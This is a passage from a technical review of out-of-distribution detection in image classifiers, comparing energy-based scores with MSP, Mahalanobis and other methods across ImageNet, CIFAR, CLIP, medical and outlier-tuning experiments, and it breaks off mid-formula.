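The maximum softmax probability (MSP) beats the minimum energy by almost 4 points on iNaturalist and by 14 on textures, but is slightly worse on NINCO. Someone who chose between the two by their iNaturalist results would therefore pick the worse one for NINCO. LogitGap has the best result on iNaturalist but scores 18 points lower on NINCO.

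In October 2026, Lee and colleagues' transformer EBM reached 90.4% on iNaturalist, about the same as CLIP or a ResNet-50 scored by minimum energy. These newer figures are all below the 98.15% from 2021, but neither CLIP nor the EBM was trained as an ImageNet classifier, so their lower scores aren't evidence that classifiers have become worse at rejecting plants.

### ImageNet-O and selection against a classifier

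ImageNet-O consists of 2,000 images from the larger ImageNet collection, all from classes outside the usual 1,000. Its makers wanted a difficult test so, according to Bitterwolf and colleagues, they kept images that a ResNet-50 trained on 200 of the ImageNet classes had confidently mislabeled.

This kind of selection can push the AUROC below 50% for a detector that works reasonably well on other images. The AUROC is the average, over the OOD images, of the share of ID images with lower energy. Suppose we keep only OOD images whose energy is below the ID median. For each image we keep, fewer than half of the ID images have lower energy, so the AUROC must be below 50%, however rare such images were in the original pool. The images in ImageNet-O were selected by the softmax confidence of a ResNet-50 rather than by energy, so the effect on the minimum energy should be weaker, and weaker still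 for networks that differ a lot from a ResNet-50.

Liang and colleagues' results for CLIP fit this. Minimum energy with CLIP had an AUROC of 77.85% on ImageNet-O, higher than on NINCO. ImageNet-O is therefore not especially hard for a network that wasn't used to select its images, and a very low score from a ResNet-50 on this set reflects how the images were selected as well as how well the detector works.

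Selecting images that a classifier labels confidently may also help explain why a fifth of ImageNet-O shows trained classes, since a confident label is sometimes correct. For instance, Bitterwolf and colleagues found pickles in the set, which overlap with ImageNet's class "cucumber".

### Blank frames, stripes and noise

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested detectors on 17 sets of 400 artificial images each, which might be expected to be easier to reject than photographs of fur seals. Some images were entirely black, white or grey, some had coloured stripes, and others contained various kinds of noise or ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled. A broken or covered camera could produce several of these kinds of image. They count a detector as failing on a set if it accepts more than 10% of the images.

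Both energies did fairly well on eight of the nine transformers with extra pretraining. On three of them, neither energy failed any of the 17 tests. On the other five, the minimum energy failed at most two tests and the free energy at most three. On the ninth transformer, a DeiT3 network that takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, the minimum energy failed seven tests and the free energy five. In its worst test there, the minimum energy accepted 75.5% of the images. It failed only two tests on a DeiT3 network for smaller images, so the general design of the network doesn't determine the result. Convolutional networks can also do poorly on artificial inputs, as Hendrycks and colleagues' ResNet-50 did on noise.

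Scores that use the feature vector directly often did worse. The Mahalanobis distance and two related methods each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks in the study. In a ConvNeXt network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image. Yet it had the best result of all on NINCO when Bitterwolf and colleagues combined it with a suitable transformer. Because a detector can do well on realistic photographs and still accept blank images, the researchers recommend reporting the number of failed tests separately from the average on NINCO.

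### Known objects in an unfamiliar style

The tests so far use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID images. In practice, a classifier will also receive blurred photographs and drawings of the classes it was trained on, and under the definition that most benchmarks use, the detector should accept them. To test whether detectors do, Zhang and colleagues added three collections to the ID images. They drew 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of damage, each at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 newly collected photographs of the original classes.

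Most of the detectors tested had an AUROC on near-OOD images more than 10 points lower on this test than on the ordinary one. The MSP of a ResNet-50 dropped from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD images and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD images. Huang and Li's grouping method lost the least on near-OOD images, falling from 72.85% to 66.17%, which put it ahead of the MSP.

These averages understate the problem, because they still include 45,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. The added images make up about 53% of the combined ID set. Since AUROC is an average over pairs, we can work out the result for the added images alone:

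60.79% = 0.47 × 76.02% + 0.53 × (AUROC on the added images)

This calculation gives about 47% for near-OOD images and about 61% for far-OOD images. On average, a drawing or damaged photograph of a known object looks slightly less in-distribution by the MSP than an object from a new class does.

The minimum energy probably has a similar weakness, because the features that produce a low energy are harder to detect in a blurred or redrawn object. Dietterich and Guyer's test with blurred objects is consistent with this.

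Many of these rejections would still be useful. The classifier's accuracy dropped from 76.18% on the ordinary photographs to 54.35% on the combined set, which implies that it labelled only about 35% of the added images correctly. If a detector flagged all the added images, every flag would count as an error under the benchmark. About two-thirds of those flags would be correct if the detector's purpose were to catch the classifier's mistakes, as Guérin and colleagues propose.

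## How much does the result depend on the model, its training and the field of use?

Most of the tests so far used only one or a few networks, so a score may have done well because of the network. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how much the score and the network each contribute. They ran 21 OOD scores on each of 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. Their eight OOD sets ranged from near-OOD photographs to MNIST digits and artificial images.

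Taken separately, the choice of score explained only 7% of the variation in AUROC and the training method 10%. The pairing of the two explained 21%, and the kind of OOD data explained 34%. Excluding the near-OOD images, which nearly every score detects poorly, raised the pairing's share to about a third. A ranking of scores on one network is therefore weak evidence about their ranking on another, even when both networks have the same architecture and training images.

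Higher accuracy doesn't always mean better detection either. Vaze and colleagues had reported that more accurate classifiers tend to be better at detecting new classes. Among these 56 networks, the AUROC rose with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.38) up to 76.19%, the accuracy that ordinary training achieves, but fell slightly above that level (−0.08).

### Training recipes that remove the signal

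For four of the networks, Krumpl and colleagues compared the largest logits on ImageNet and on the iNaturalist plants. MixUp averages the pixels of two training images and trains the network to predict both labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and weights the two labels by area. The TorchVision 2 training recipe combines both with label smoothing and several other changes. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the correct label to all the others. The last column gives the result for ReAct, which caps unusually large activations before computing the energy.

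| Training | Accuracy | FPR95, minimum energy | FPR95, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.19% | 30.62% | 16.75% |
| MixUp | 77.55% | 57.70% | 40.46% |
| CutMix | 78.62% | 70.93% | 58.51% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.92% | 77.52% | 88.55% |

The first figure for the minimum energy almost equals Liang and colleagues' result for a ResNet-50, so these percentages are probably also shares of ImageNet photographs wrongly flagged. If so, the most accurate of the four networks wrongly flags more than three quarters of these photographs.

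Label smoothing is the easiest of these changes to analyse. If the amount of smoothing is α and there are K labels, the target probability is 1 − α + α/K for the correct label and α/K for each of the others. The loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal these targets, which requires the correct logit to exceed each of the others by

gap = log(1 + K(1 − α)/α)

With label smoothing at α = 0.1 and 1,000 labels, the ideal gap between the correct label's logit and each of the others is 9.1. If the average logit is zero, the ideal minimum energy is then about −9.1 for every training image. Once the top probability exceeds 0.9001, a training step raises the energy again. Without smoothing there is no such limit, so training can keep lowering the energy of a clear photograph, though more and more slowly.

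A narrower range of energies harms detection only if it makes the energies of in-distribution and OOD images overlap more. Suppose ordinary training gives a clear photograph of a truck an energy of −18, a typical one −12, and an OOD picture with a few truck-like features −8. Smoothing moves the first two towards −9.1 but does not raise the third. On the familiarity view, the extra wheels and windows in a clear photograph stop lowering the energy once the logit has reached its target, so an image with only some of the features can reach a similar energy.

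Training on mixed images has a similar effect. Suppose a classifier has two labels, cat and dog. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog should get probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so its logits should differ by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose also that a blend's logits are the same weighted average of the two images' logits. If the correct logit of an unmixed image leads by a, the blend's logits differ by 0.7a − 0.3a = 0.4a, so a has to be about 2.1. An unmixed cat would then get a top probability of only 0.89. Real networks are not linear in this way, so training on mixed images holds the lead down less strongly than in the example, but ordinary training does not hold it down at all.

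The networks' confidence fits this explanation. Calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, rose from 3.6 percentage points with ordinary training to 41.3 with TorchVision 2. A network that is right 80.9% of the time can be overconfident by at most 19.1 points on average, so more than half of the 41.3-point gap must come from confidence that is too low. Krumpl and colleagues also found that, with each successive recipe in the table, the feature vectors became shorter and less varied, and the largest logits of ImageNet photographs and plants overlapped more.

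Not every change to the training images has this effect. AugMix blends several distorted copies of one photograph and keeps its label. Its accuracy was 77.63%, almost the same as MixUp's. But its AUROC, averaged over all 21 scores and eight OOD sets, was 89.72%, compared with 84.13% for MixUp. PixMix, which blends photographs with abstract pictures and also keeps the label, reached an accuracy of 78.18% and an average AUROC of 87.29%. CutMix was only slightly more accurate and averaged 79.65%. These comparisons suggest that dividing the label lowers AUROC more than altering the image does, although the averages cover many scores besides the minimum energy.

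TorchVision 2 changes many things at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the damage comes from label smoothing. *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) tested smoothing by itself and found that it always made OOD detection worse, and more smoothing made it worse still. One of its explanations is that smoothing trains the network to be slightly uncertain about ID images, much as outlier exposure trains it to be uncertain about OOD images. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024), which did not test OOD detection, found that smoothing made the free energy much worse at picking out misclassified images, and attributes this to the largest logit dominating that score.

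Some other scores, such as GRAM, depend less on the recipe. GRAM compares correlations between activations in several layers with those of the training images. Its average AUROC across the recipes was only 1.7 percentage points below its result with ordinary training. ReAct, however, gives the best result in the first row of the table and the worst in the last, because it relies on a pattern of activations that the newer recipes remove.

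### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also varied the type of network. They trained VGG-13, a small convolutional network, from scratch in three ways, and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The ID data were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. They sorted six OOD sets into near, middle and far by their distance from the ID data in the features of CLIP, an image-text model. Four kinds of trained network, four ID datasets and three distances make 48 settings, and in each they identified which of 22 scores tied for best.

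| Distance of OOD images | Most frequent winners, VGG-13 | Most frequent winners, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Minimum energy and free energy | No consistent winner; the minimum energy is one of several |
| Middle | Free energy, CTM and fDBD | Reconstruction error of the features |
| Far | CTM, fDBD and NNGuide | pNML, Residual and ViM |

CTM uses the angle between a feature vector and the typical vector of a class. fDBD uses the distance to the boundaries between classes, and NNGuide uses the similarity to the nearest training images. Reconstruction error, Residual and ViM measure how much of the feature vector lies outside the directions in which ID features usually vary.

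The winning scores are those with the lowest AUGRC, a measure of how many errors a detector accepts as it accepts more inputs, so the study doesn't give a comparable AUROC for each score. The choice of measure seems to matter little, because the winner by AUGRC was also among the best by FPR95 in 83% of the settings. The comparison leaves out ID images that the classifier got wrong, so flagging them doesn't improve a score's result.

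The minimum energy thus did best when OOD images were close to the training classes and the network was convolutional. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference between the networks to neural collapse, an interpretation they describe as exploratory. In VGG-13, the weight vector of each label nearly matched the mean feature vector of its class, with a mismatch of 0.03 to 0.13, where 0 is a perfect match. In the transformer, the mismatch was 0.85 to 1.27. A logit measures how far a feature vector extends along the label's weight vector, so it measures resemblance to the class less well when the class's own features point in a different direction.

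We can sometimes use a network's geometry to narrow the choice of score without any OOD images. A predictor that learned from the VGG-13 networks did this well for ResNet-18, another convolutional network. Its shortlists averaged eight scores, and the best score on each came 55% to 80% closer to the best possible choice than the strongest single score did. But for 47 ImageNet networks and for the fine-tuned transformers, its shortlists were about as good as random ones of the same length.

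The transformer also differed from VGG-13 in its pretraining, so the study can't separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. Krumpl and colleagues tested four vision transformers trained on ImageNet alone. These were more accurate than the ResNet-50 networks but no better at detection, averaged over the scores. The architecture alone evidently doesn't determine the result, since even among transformers, the minimum energy beat the MSP on Shijo and colleagues' Swin Transformer but lost to it on the ViT-B/16 in *TriScore*.

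### Image-text models

CLIP has no last layer with a weight vector for each class. It turns an image into a vector v and a text such as "a photo of a dog" into a vector c_k in the same space, and it compares the two by the cosine of the angle between them. To use it as a classifier, one writes a text for every label and computes

f_k(x) = s cos(v, c_k)

where s is a scale that CLIP learned in training, about 100. The minimum energy is therefore minus s times the highest similarity between the image and any label's text. The length of the feature vector, which contributes to the energy of an ordinary classifier, has no effect here.

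The scale matters much more for the free energy than for the minimum energy. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 labels. An ID image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own label and 0.15 with each of the others, and an OOD image has a cosine of 0.17 with every label.

| | Minimum energy, ID | Minimum energy, OOD | Free energy, ID | Free energy, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | −0.30 | −0.17 | −7.058 | −7.078 |
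| s = 100 | −30 | −17 | −30.00 | −23.91 |

The minimum energy ranks the two images correctly at either scale. With raw cosines, the free energy ranks them in the wrong order, because 999 slightly higher similarities together outweigh a single much higher one.

CLIP's training also constrains the energies in a way that ordinary training does not. The network has to pick out the matching text for each image in a batch, and the matching image for each text. The first task alone would allow all of an image's logits to shift by the same arbitrary amount, as ordinary cross-entropy training does. The second task compares different images with the same text, so shifting only one image's logits would change the loss. This constraint is closer to what LeCun and colleagues said a detector needs.

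In *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied how well CLIP's similarities between images and label texts separate ImageNet from OOD images. They found that an image's highest similarity to any label's text tends to be greater for ID images than for OOD images, as a detector based on the minimum energy requires. Separation improved when they also gave CLIP a text for everything else, such as "an unrelated object", and subtracted the image's similarity to that text.

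For example, a photograph of a dog might have a similarity of 0.28 to "dog" and 0.20 to "an unrelated object", and an OOD picture might have 0.29 and 0.27. The OOD picture looks more ID if we use only the highest similarity to a label, but subtracting the similarity to "an unrelated object" gives 0.08 for the dog and 0.02 for the OOD picture, which ranks them correctly. In energy terms, "an unrelated object" is a "none of the above" label whose energy depends on the image, whereas an ordinary threshold gives that label the same energy for every image.

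This may also be why the MSP does so well with CLIP. It too compares one image's similarities to the different labels, so an image's general tendency to match any text cancels out. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the MSP beat the minimum energy by 14 points on textures. Lee, Cao and colleagues report that textures lie close to ImageNet photographs in CLIP's space and are hard to detect.

They also found that these detectors tolerate noise in the images but are very sensitive to the wording of the texts. The texts take the place of the weight vectors, so rewording them changes the energy of every image. A threshold set with one wording may be wrong for another, even with the same network and images.

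### Medical images

The minimum energy performed worst in the medical tests. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 scores on three benchmarks assembled from 14 medical datasets. The first benchmark's classifier distinguishes dividing cells in tumour tissue from lookalikes and from everything else. The second identifies the instrument in frames from gallbladder operations, and the third separates brain scans of healthy people from those of people with Alzheimer's disease. The table gives AUROCs for near-OOD images.

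| ID data | Minimum energy | Free energy | MSP | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | 56.58% | 56.85% | 55.90% | 62.67% |
| Surgical instruments | 40.17% | 40.18% | 50.16% | 81.14% |
| Brain scans | 49.47% | 49.39% | 53.50% | 98.40% |
| Average | 48.74% | 48.81% | 53.19% | 80.74% |

On average, both energies are slightly worse than guessing. ViM adds the free energy to the part of the feature vector that lies outside the usual ID directions, so its success must come from that part of the vector. The ranking is reversed on ImageNet's near-OOD images, where ViM had an AUROC of 72.08% and the minimum energy had 76.46%. Gutbrod and colleagues' comparison favours ViM a little, because they tuned the adjustable scores on OOD validation images and the minimum energy has nothing to tune.

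The MDSEns score did even better, averaging 96.14%. It is a weighted sum of Mahalanobis distances from many layers of the network, with weights learned from ID and OOD examples. Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the average may be misleading. MDSEns separated tumour cells almost perfectly when the OOD images differed in both scanner and tumour type, but did much worse when only the tumour type differed, so it seems to respond mainly to the look of the images.

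The surgical frames show how unfamiliar inputs can get lower energy than familiar ones. The classifier gave real graspers an average top probability of 79%, but in videos of robotic operations on pigs, it labelled many of the unfamiliar instruments "grasper" with an average probability of 94%. Moderate smoke had a similar effect. The free energy separated clear frames from smoky ones with an AUROC of only 23.74%, which means the smoky frame had the lower energy in about three quarters of pairs.

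Some of these results are errors only under a broad definition of OOD. A smoky frame still shows one of the trained instruments, and a dividing cell from another kind of tumour is still a dividing cell. Pictures of bowel polyps got high scores for "no instrument", which is correct because they don't contain one. Under the definition that most image benchmarks use, low energy would be right for such images. A hospital may still want to flag them because nobody has checked the classifier on that scanner or disease, and the minimum energy failed for that purpose.

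As argued earlier, with two labels and a constant average logit, the minimum energy and the MSP would rank all inputs identically. In the brain-scan experiment, however, the minimum energy had an AUROC of 69.73% for scans of the heart and abdomen, while the MSP had 78.45%. The average logit must therefore vary between inputs in this network, and that variation made detection worse.

Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that features work better than logits here because medical images vary less than photographs and the classifiers have few classes. The standard deviation of the pixel values was about 0.15 in two of their in-distribution datasets and 0.23 in ImageNet. They do not establish the exact cause.

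### Classifiers for one kind of image

The eight collections that Yang, Kar and colleagues used, such as satellite photographs and pictures of food, have the same lack of variety. When the OOD images were of a different kind from the ID images, the free energy's AUROC was about nine points below that of the Mahalanobis distance. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the OOD images, the energy wrongly flagged 52.7% of ID images and the distance 25.6%. When the OOD images were held-out classes of the same kind, no ordinary score did well. The best was ViM, with an AUROC of 73.70%, less than a point above the free energy.

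Starting from a better network didn't improve detection with the free energy. Before fine-tuning, DINOv2's features separated other kinds of image almost perfectly. After Yang, Kar and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on each collection, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 91.36% and the free energy 79.77%. Fine-tuning reduced the variety of the features. In six of the eight collections, the features of the trained ResNet-50 varied in only about as many directions as there were classes, which leaves little room to represent anything that all the classes share.

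Adjusting the activations with ReAct didn't help either. Its AUROC here was 80.78%, slightly below that of the plain free energy, although it had cut FPR95 on the plants by almost half in Krumpl and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50.

### Conditions that recur among the successes

The minimum energy worked well mostly in convolutional networks trained with labels that assign each image wholly to one class, and on classes different enough to require many different features. The OOD images in the successful tests usually lacked the objects that define the classes, as the iNaturalist plant images do. All these results are for inputs that nobody has tampered with, and tampering can make an energy-based detector much less reliable.

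None of these conditions guarantees success. Varied classes are not always necessary, since the minimum energy detected unseen MNIST digits very well even though all digits look much alike. A large number of classes is not necessary either. The energy also worked fairly well on CIFAR-10, which has only ten. The evidence for undivided labels is the strongest because Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture and dataset fixed. The evidence on variety comes from comparing studies that also differ in their networks, the number of classes and what they count as OOD.

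## Can the gap in energy be trained in or repaired?

Ordinary training never compares the energies of ID and OOD inputs, so any gap between them is a by-product. Researchers have tried to widen the gap by adding OOD images to the training data, by changing the features or the last layer, and by combining the energy with a second score. Most of their results are for the free energy.

### Training with outliers

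Liu and colleagues took a finished classifier and trained it for ten more passes through the data, this time with two kinds of image. One was the usual labelled ID images. The other was unlabelled outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small pictures from the web, from which they had removed every CIFAR image. They minimised

loss = −log p(y|x_in) + λ [max(0, F(x_in) − m_in)² + max(0, m_out − F(x_out))²]

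The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises an ID image whose free energy is above the margin m_in, and the third penalises an outlier whose free energy is below the margin m_out. The weight λ was 0.1. The best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-10, and m_in = −27 and m_out = −5 for CIFAR-100.

These values come from the appendix. The main text lists the candidate values the other way round, which must be a slip, because with m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, every image could have an energy of −14 without penalty and the loss would create no gap.

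With the appendix margins, an ID image with energy −11 adds 0.1 × 12² = 14.4 to the loss, while an outlier with energy −7 adds 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. The ID photograph and the house number in Liu and colleagues' example had energies close to these. For such images, the extra training mostly lowers ID energies.

Unlike the classification loss, the two penalties depend on the overall level of an image's energies, so that level now has a target.

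The table gives averages over the same six OOD sets as before. Outlier exposure, which scores inputs by MSP, used the same outliers and the same amount of extra training.

| ID data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Free energy, no outliers | 33.01% | 91.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 8.53% | 98.30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy tuning | 3.32% | 98.92% |
| CIFAR-100 | Free energy, no outliers | 73.60% | 79.56% |
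| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 58.10% | 85.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy tuning | 47.55% | 88.46% |

Liu and colleagues tuned each network only once, but the improvements are far too large to be due to chance. Accuracy barely changed, and the tuning took about six minutes on one graphics processor.

On CIFAR-100, the tuned detector still accepted almost half of the OOD images, and the gains were uneven. The share of house numbers it accepted fell from 85.82% to 28.97%, but the share for LSUN-Resize, a set of shrunken scene photographs, fell only from 79.47% to 64.83%. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance accepted 21.23% of those scenes without energy tuning. The original network's features therefore already contained much of the information needed to detect the scenes, but training with outliers did not make the energy reflect it.

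### What the tuned energy measures

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* derives the energy that this training would produce with unlimited data and a fully flexible network. Let p(in|x) be the probability that an image x came from the ID data rather than from the outliers, when both are equally likely sources. For energies between the two margins, the expected penalty for x is

p(in|x) (F − m_in)² + (1 − p(in|x)) (m_out − F)²

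Setting the derivative with respect to F to zero gives the optimum

−F*(x) = p(in|x) (m_out − m_in) − m_out

This is easier to read as F* = p(in|x) m_in + (1 − p(in|x)) m_out, a weighted average of the two margins. With the CIFAR-10 margins, it gives these energies:

| p(in\|x) | Optimal free energy |
|---|---|
| 1 | −23 |
| 0.5 | −14 |
| 0 | −5 |

The tuned energy thus ranks images in the same order as a classifier trained only to separate the ID data from the chosen outliers.

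The proof relies on the same freedom that caused trouble for the density view, which is that adding one number to all the logits changes the energy but not the class probabilities. The logits that classify best can therefore be shifted until the energy reaches its target, so in the ideal case classification and energy tuning don't compete. Real networks use the same weights for both tasks, and tuning the energy can lower accuracy. When *Breaking Down* repeated the tuning with different outliers, accuracy fell from 95.16% to 94.13% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 73.47% on CIFAR-100.

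It also follows from the theorem that the tuned energy doesn't measure density. An image that is ten times as common in the ID data as among the outliers has p(in|x) = 10/11 and an optimal energy of −21.4, however rare that kind of image is. The tuned energy is a form of the likelihood ratio that Zhang and Wischik recommend. Such a ratio requires a guess about the OOD data, which is made here by choosing the outliers.

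With ten labels, the minimum energy is at most about 2.3 above the free energy. That is small compared with the 18 units between the margins, so the gap in minimum energy should be nearly as large as the gap in free energy.

### When OOD inputs are unlike the outliers

Suppose we tune a classifier of dog breeds with landscapes as the outliers. A photograph of a wolf looks much more like the ID photographs of dogs than the landscapes, so p(in|x) is close to 1 and the tuned energy should be low. If a kind of image appears in neither set, such as a medical scan, we can't predict its energy from the theorem, because no training image constrains it.

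*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports results for CIFAR-10 classifiers tuned with either Tiny Images or OpenImages (about nine million photographs) as the outlier set. The table shows the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. The networks for the two outlier sets were trained differently, so each has its own untuned baseline, which uses the MSP as its score.

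| OOD test set | Untuned baseline | Energy tuned with OpenImages | Untuned baseline | Energy tuned with Tiny Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImages | 63.71% | 1.44% | 66.38% | 28.26% |
| Tiny Images | 53.44% | 53.98% | 60.53% | 8.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.43% | 65.60% | 62.91% | 30.03% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 47.87% | 10.39% | 48.33% | 1.58% |
| CelebA (faces) | 76.00% | 0.15% | 83.79% | 1.19% |

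Each detector performs best, or nearly best, on new images from its own outlier set. Both also do very well on faces and house numbers, so tuning can carry over to other OOD sets. But tuning with OpenImages did not improve detection on Tiny Images and was slightly worse than the baseline on CIFAR-100. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 76.90%, compared with 89.61% for the untuned network's MSP.

A likely reason is that both CIFAR datasets were originally part of Tiny Images. Outliers from that collection differ from CIFAR images only in what they show, so the network has to learn from the content. With OpenImages, it may find an easier difference. *Breaking Down* warns that resizing the outliers by a different method is enough for a network to separate the training sets perfectly while learning nothing that helps with new OOD data.

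However, well-matched outliers do not guarantee good detection. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and Tiny Images as the outliers, the tuned energy accepted 84.27% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the untuned MSP's 81.97%.

A more extreme experiment used only house numbers as outliers for CIFAR-10. It did not include energy tuning, but it included a network output trained to separate ID images from outliers. According to the theorem, this output should rank images the same way as energy tuning. It accepted none of the house numbers, but it accepted 95.67% of classroom photographs and 100% of random noise images.

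*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports a smaller test of the same kind, with handwritten Japanese characters from KMNIST as the ID data and MNIST digits as the OOD data. Without tuning, the free energy had an AUROC of 89.6%. Tuning with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers raised it only to 91.4%, while tuning with EMNIST raised it to 99.8%. EMNIST extends MNIST with handwritten letters, and most versions also contain digits, so the 99.8% may come from using outliers that are almost the same as the test images.

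Including the classifier's uncertainty in the score offers some protection against badly chosen outliers. One detector in *Breaking Down* has an extra "background" label, trained on OpenImages. It accepted 72.00% of CIFAR-100 images when its score was p(in|x), the probability that the image is not background. The same network accepted 55.16% when the score was the highest probability of any CIFAR-10 label. This second score is p(in|x) multiplied by the classifier's confidence, so it can still be low when p(in|x) is wrongly high, unless the classifier is confidently wrong too.

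### Changing the loss or making the outliers

A classifier usually assigns outliers to some labels much more often than to others. In road scenes, for example, it may label most pasted-in objects "road". Choi, Jeong and Choi (2023), in *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection*, penalize outliers more heavily when they resemble these frequent labels. They count how often the network assigns an outlier to each label. For each outlier, they average these frequencies, weighted by its class probabilities, and use the result to raise its margin and its weight in the loss.

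Suppose a classifier assigns 70% of outliers to "road", 20% to "building" and 10% to "sky". The average of an outlier's label probabilities, weighted by these shares, is 0.645 if the probabilities are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and 0.135 if they are 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. In the simplest version of the method, the first outlier's penalty has almost five times the weight of the second's.

The benefit is clearest when the ID classes are also unequal. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the largest class has 100 times as many images as the smallest, the balanced loss lowered FPR95 from 33.79% to 30.60%. On ordinary CIFAR-10, FPR95 fell only from 14.82% to 14.51%.

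*Revisiting Energy-Based Model* makes outliers from the training images instead of collecting them. It rotates or blurs the images, cuts pieces out, rearranges their parts, adds noise or keeps only the edges. The network then learns to give these altered images higher energy than the originals.

It also objects to Liu and colleagues' loss. Using energy in place of the negative log density leaves out the normalizing constant Z. This is harmless once the network is trained, but Z changes whenever the weights change, so lowering an image's energy during training need not raise its density. The paper's own loss uses only the difference between the energies of an altered image and an ordinary one, so Z cancels.

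This objection matters only if the aim is to estimate a density. As the theorem shows, Liu and colleagues' loss has a well-defined optimum without Z, and that optimum is a comparison with the outliers. They also tried a loss based on differences in energy, but preferred two fixed margins because the energies themselves did not stabilise. The difference loss still did better in the tests with altered images, at least on the harder dataset.

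| ID data | Minimum energy, untuned | Free energy, untuned | Two margins | Difference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.90% | 90.00% | 96.22% | 96.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.14% | 80.15% | 83.32% | 88.03% |

These are average AUROCs over six OOD sets. The choice of alteration matters, as does the choice of outliers. For CIFAR-10, rotation alone gave 95.83%, while noise alone gave 88.03%, worse than no tuning. The difference loss also reduced a ResNet-18's AUROC from 79.05% to 75.22% with CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, although it improved detection with two larger networks.

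This training deliberately raises the energy of rotated ID images, even though a rotated photograph of a dog still shows a dog. If users want the classifier to accept photographs taken at an angle, the detector will now wrongly flag some of them. These averages don't measure how often this happens, because the OOD sets in the table contain no altered ID images.

### Editing the feature vector

Other methods leave the trained network unchanged. They change an image's feature vector and compute the energy from the resulting logits. The predicted label can still come from the original vector, so accuracy doesn't have to drop.

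ReAct, which Sun, Guo and Li proposed in 2021, caps large activations. Two other common edits are ASH and SCALE. ASH sets an image's smaller activations to zero and can enlarge the rest to compensate. SCALE keeps all the activations but multiplies them by a factor calculated from that image's activations. The factor has to differ between images to be useful. If the last layer has no constants, tripling every image's feature vector would triple every minimum energy and leave the ranking unchanged.

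For example, suppose the cap is 5, and the winning label has a weight of 1 for each of four features, has no constant, and still wins after the edit.

| Image | Activations | Minimum energy | Activations after the cap | Minimum energy after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, typical | (4, 3, 4, 2) | −13 | (4, 3, 4, 2) | −13 |
| ID, very clear | (9, 6, 3, 3) | −21 | (5, 5, 3, 3) | −16 |
| Far-OOD, one extreme activation | (15, 1, 0, 1) | −17 | (5, 1, 0, 1) | −7 |
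| Near-OOD, several familiar features | (5, 4, 4, 4) | −17 | (5, 4, 4, 4) | −17 |

Before the edit, both OOD images have lower energy than the typical ID image and higher energy than the very clear one. The cap correctly raises the far-OOD image's energy above that of both ID images. It also raises the energy of the very clear ID image, but it doesn't change the energy of the near-OOD image, which comes from several ordinary activations. The near-OOD image now has the lowest energy of the four, so it looks more ID than either ID image.

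The measured results partly follow this pattern. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares the three edits by the free energy's average AUROC on the OpenOOD benchmarks.

| Edit | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.58% | 91.21% | 82.50% | 90.86% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 81.87% | 92.31% |
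| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 82.38% | 93.90% |
| SCALE | 82.55% | 86.39% | 84.84% | 93.98% |

On ImageNet-200, all three edits improve far-OOD detection by 1.5 to 3.1 points. Only SCALE improves near-OOD detection, by 2.3 points. ReAct and ASH make it slightly worse, but their losses are within the variation between training runs. On CIFAR-10, all three edits make both kinds of detection worse, and ASH lowers AUROC by more than 12 points on each.

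ReAct caps the largest activations, while ASH removes the smallest. Both help with far-OOD images on ImageNet-200, which suggests that the energy of an unedited network includes noise from more than one source. However, none of the edits is a safe default, as Krumpl and colleagues' results for ReAct also showed.

### Changing the last layer during training

If a few extreme activations cause trouble, we could also train the network not to depend on them. The method in *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns* (2026), called SPCP, does this by capping the individual terms of each logit:

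f_k(x) = Σ_j min(w_kj h_j(x), λ) + b_k

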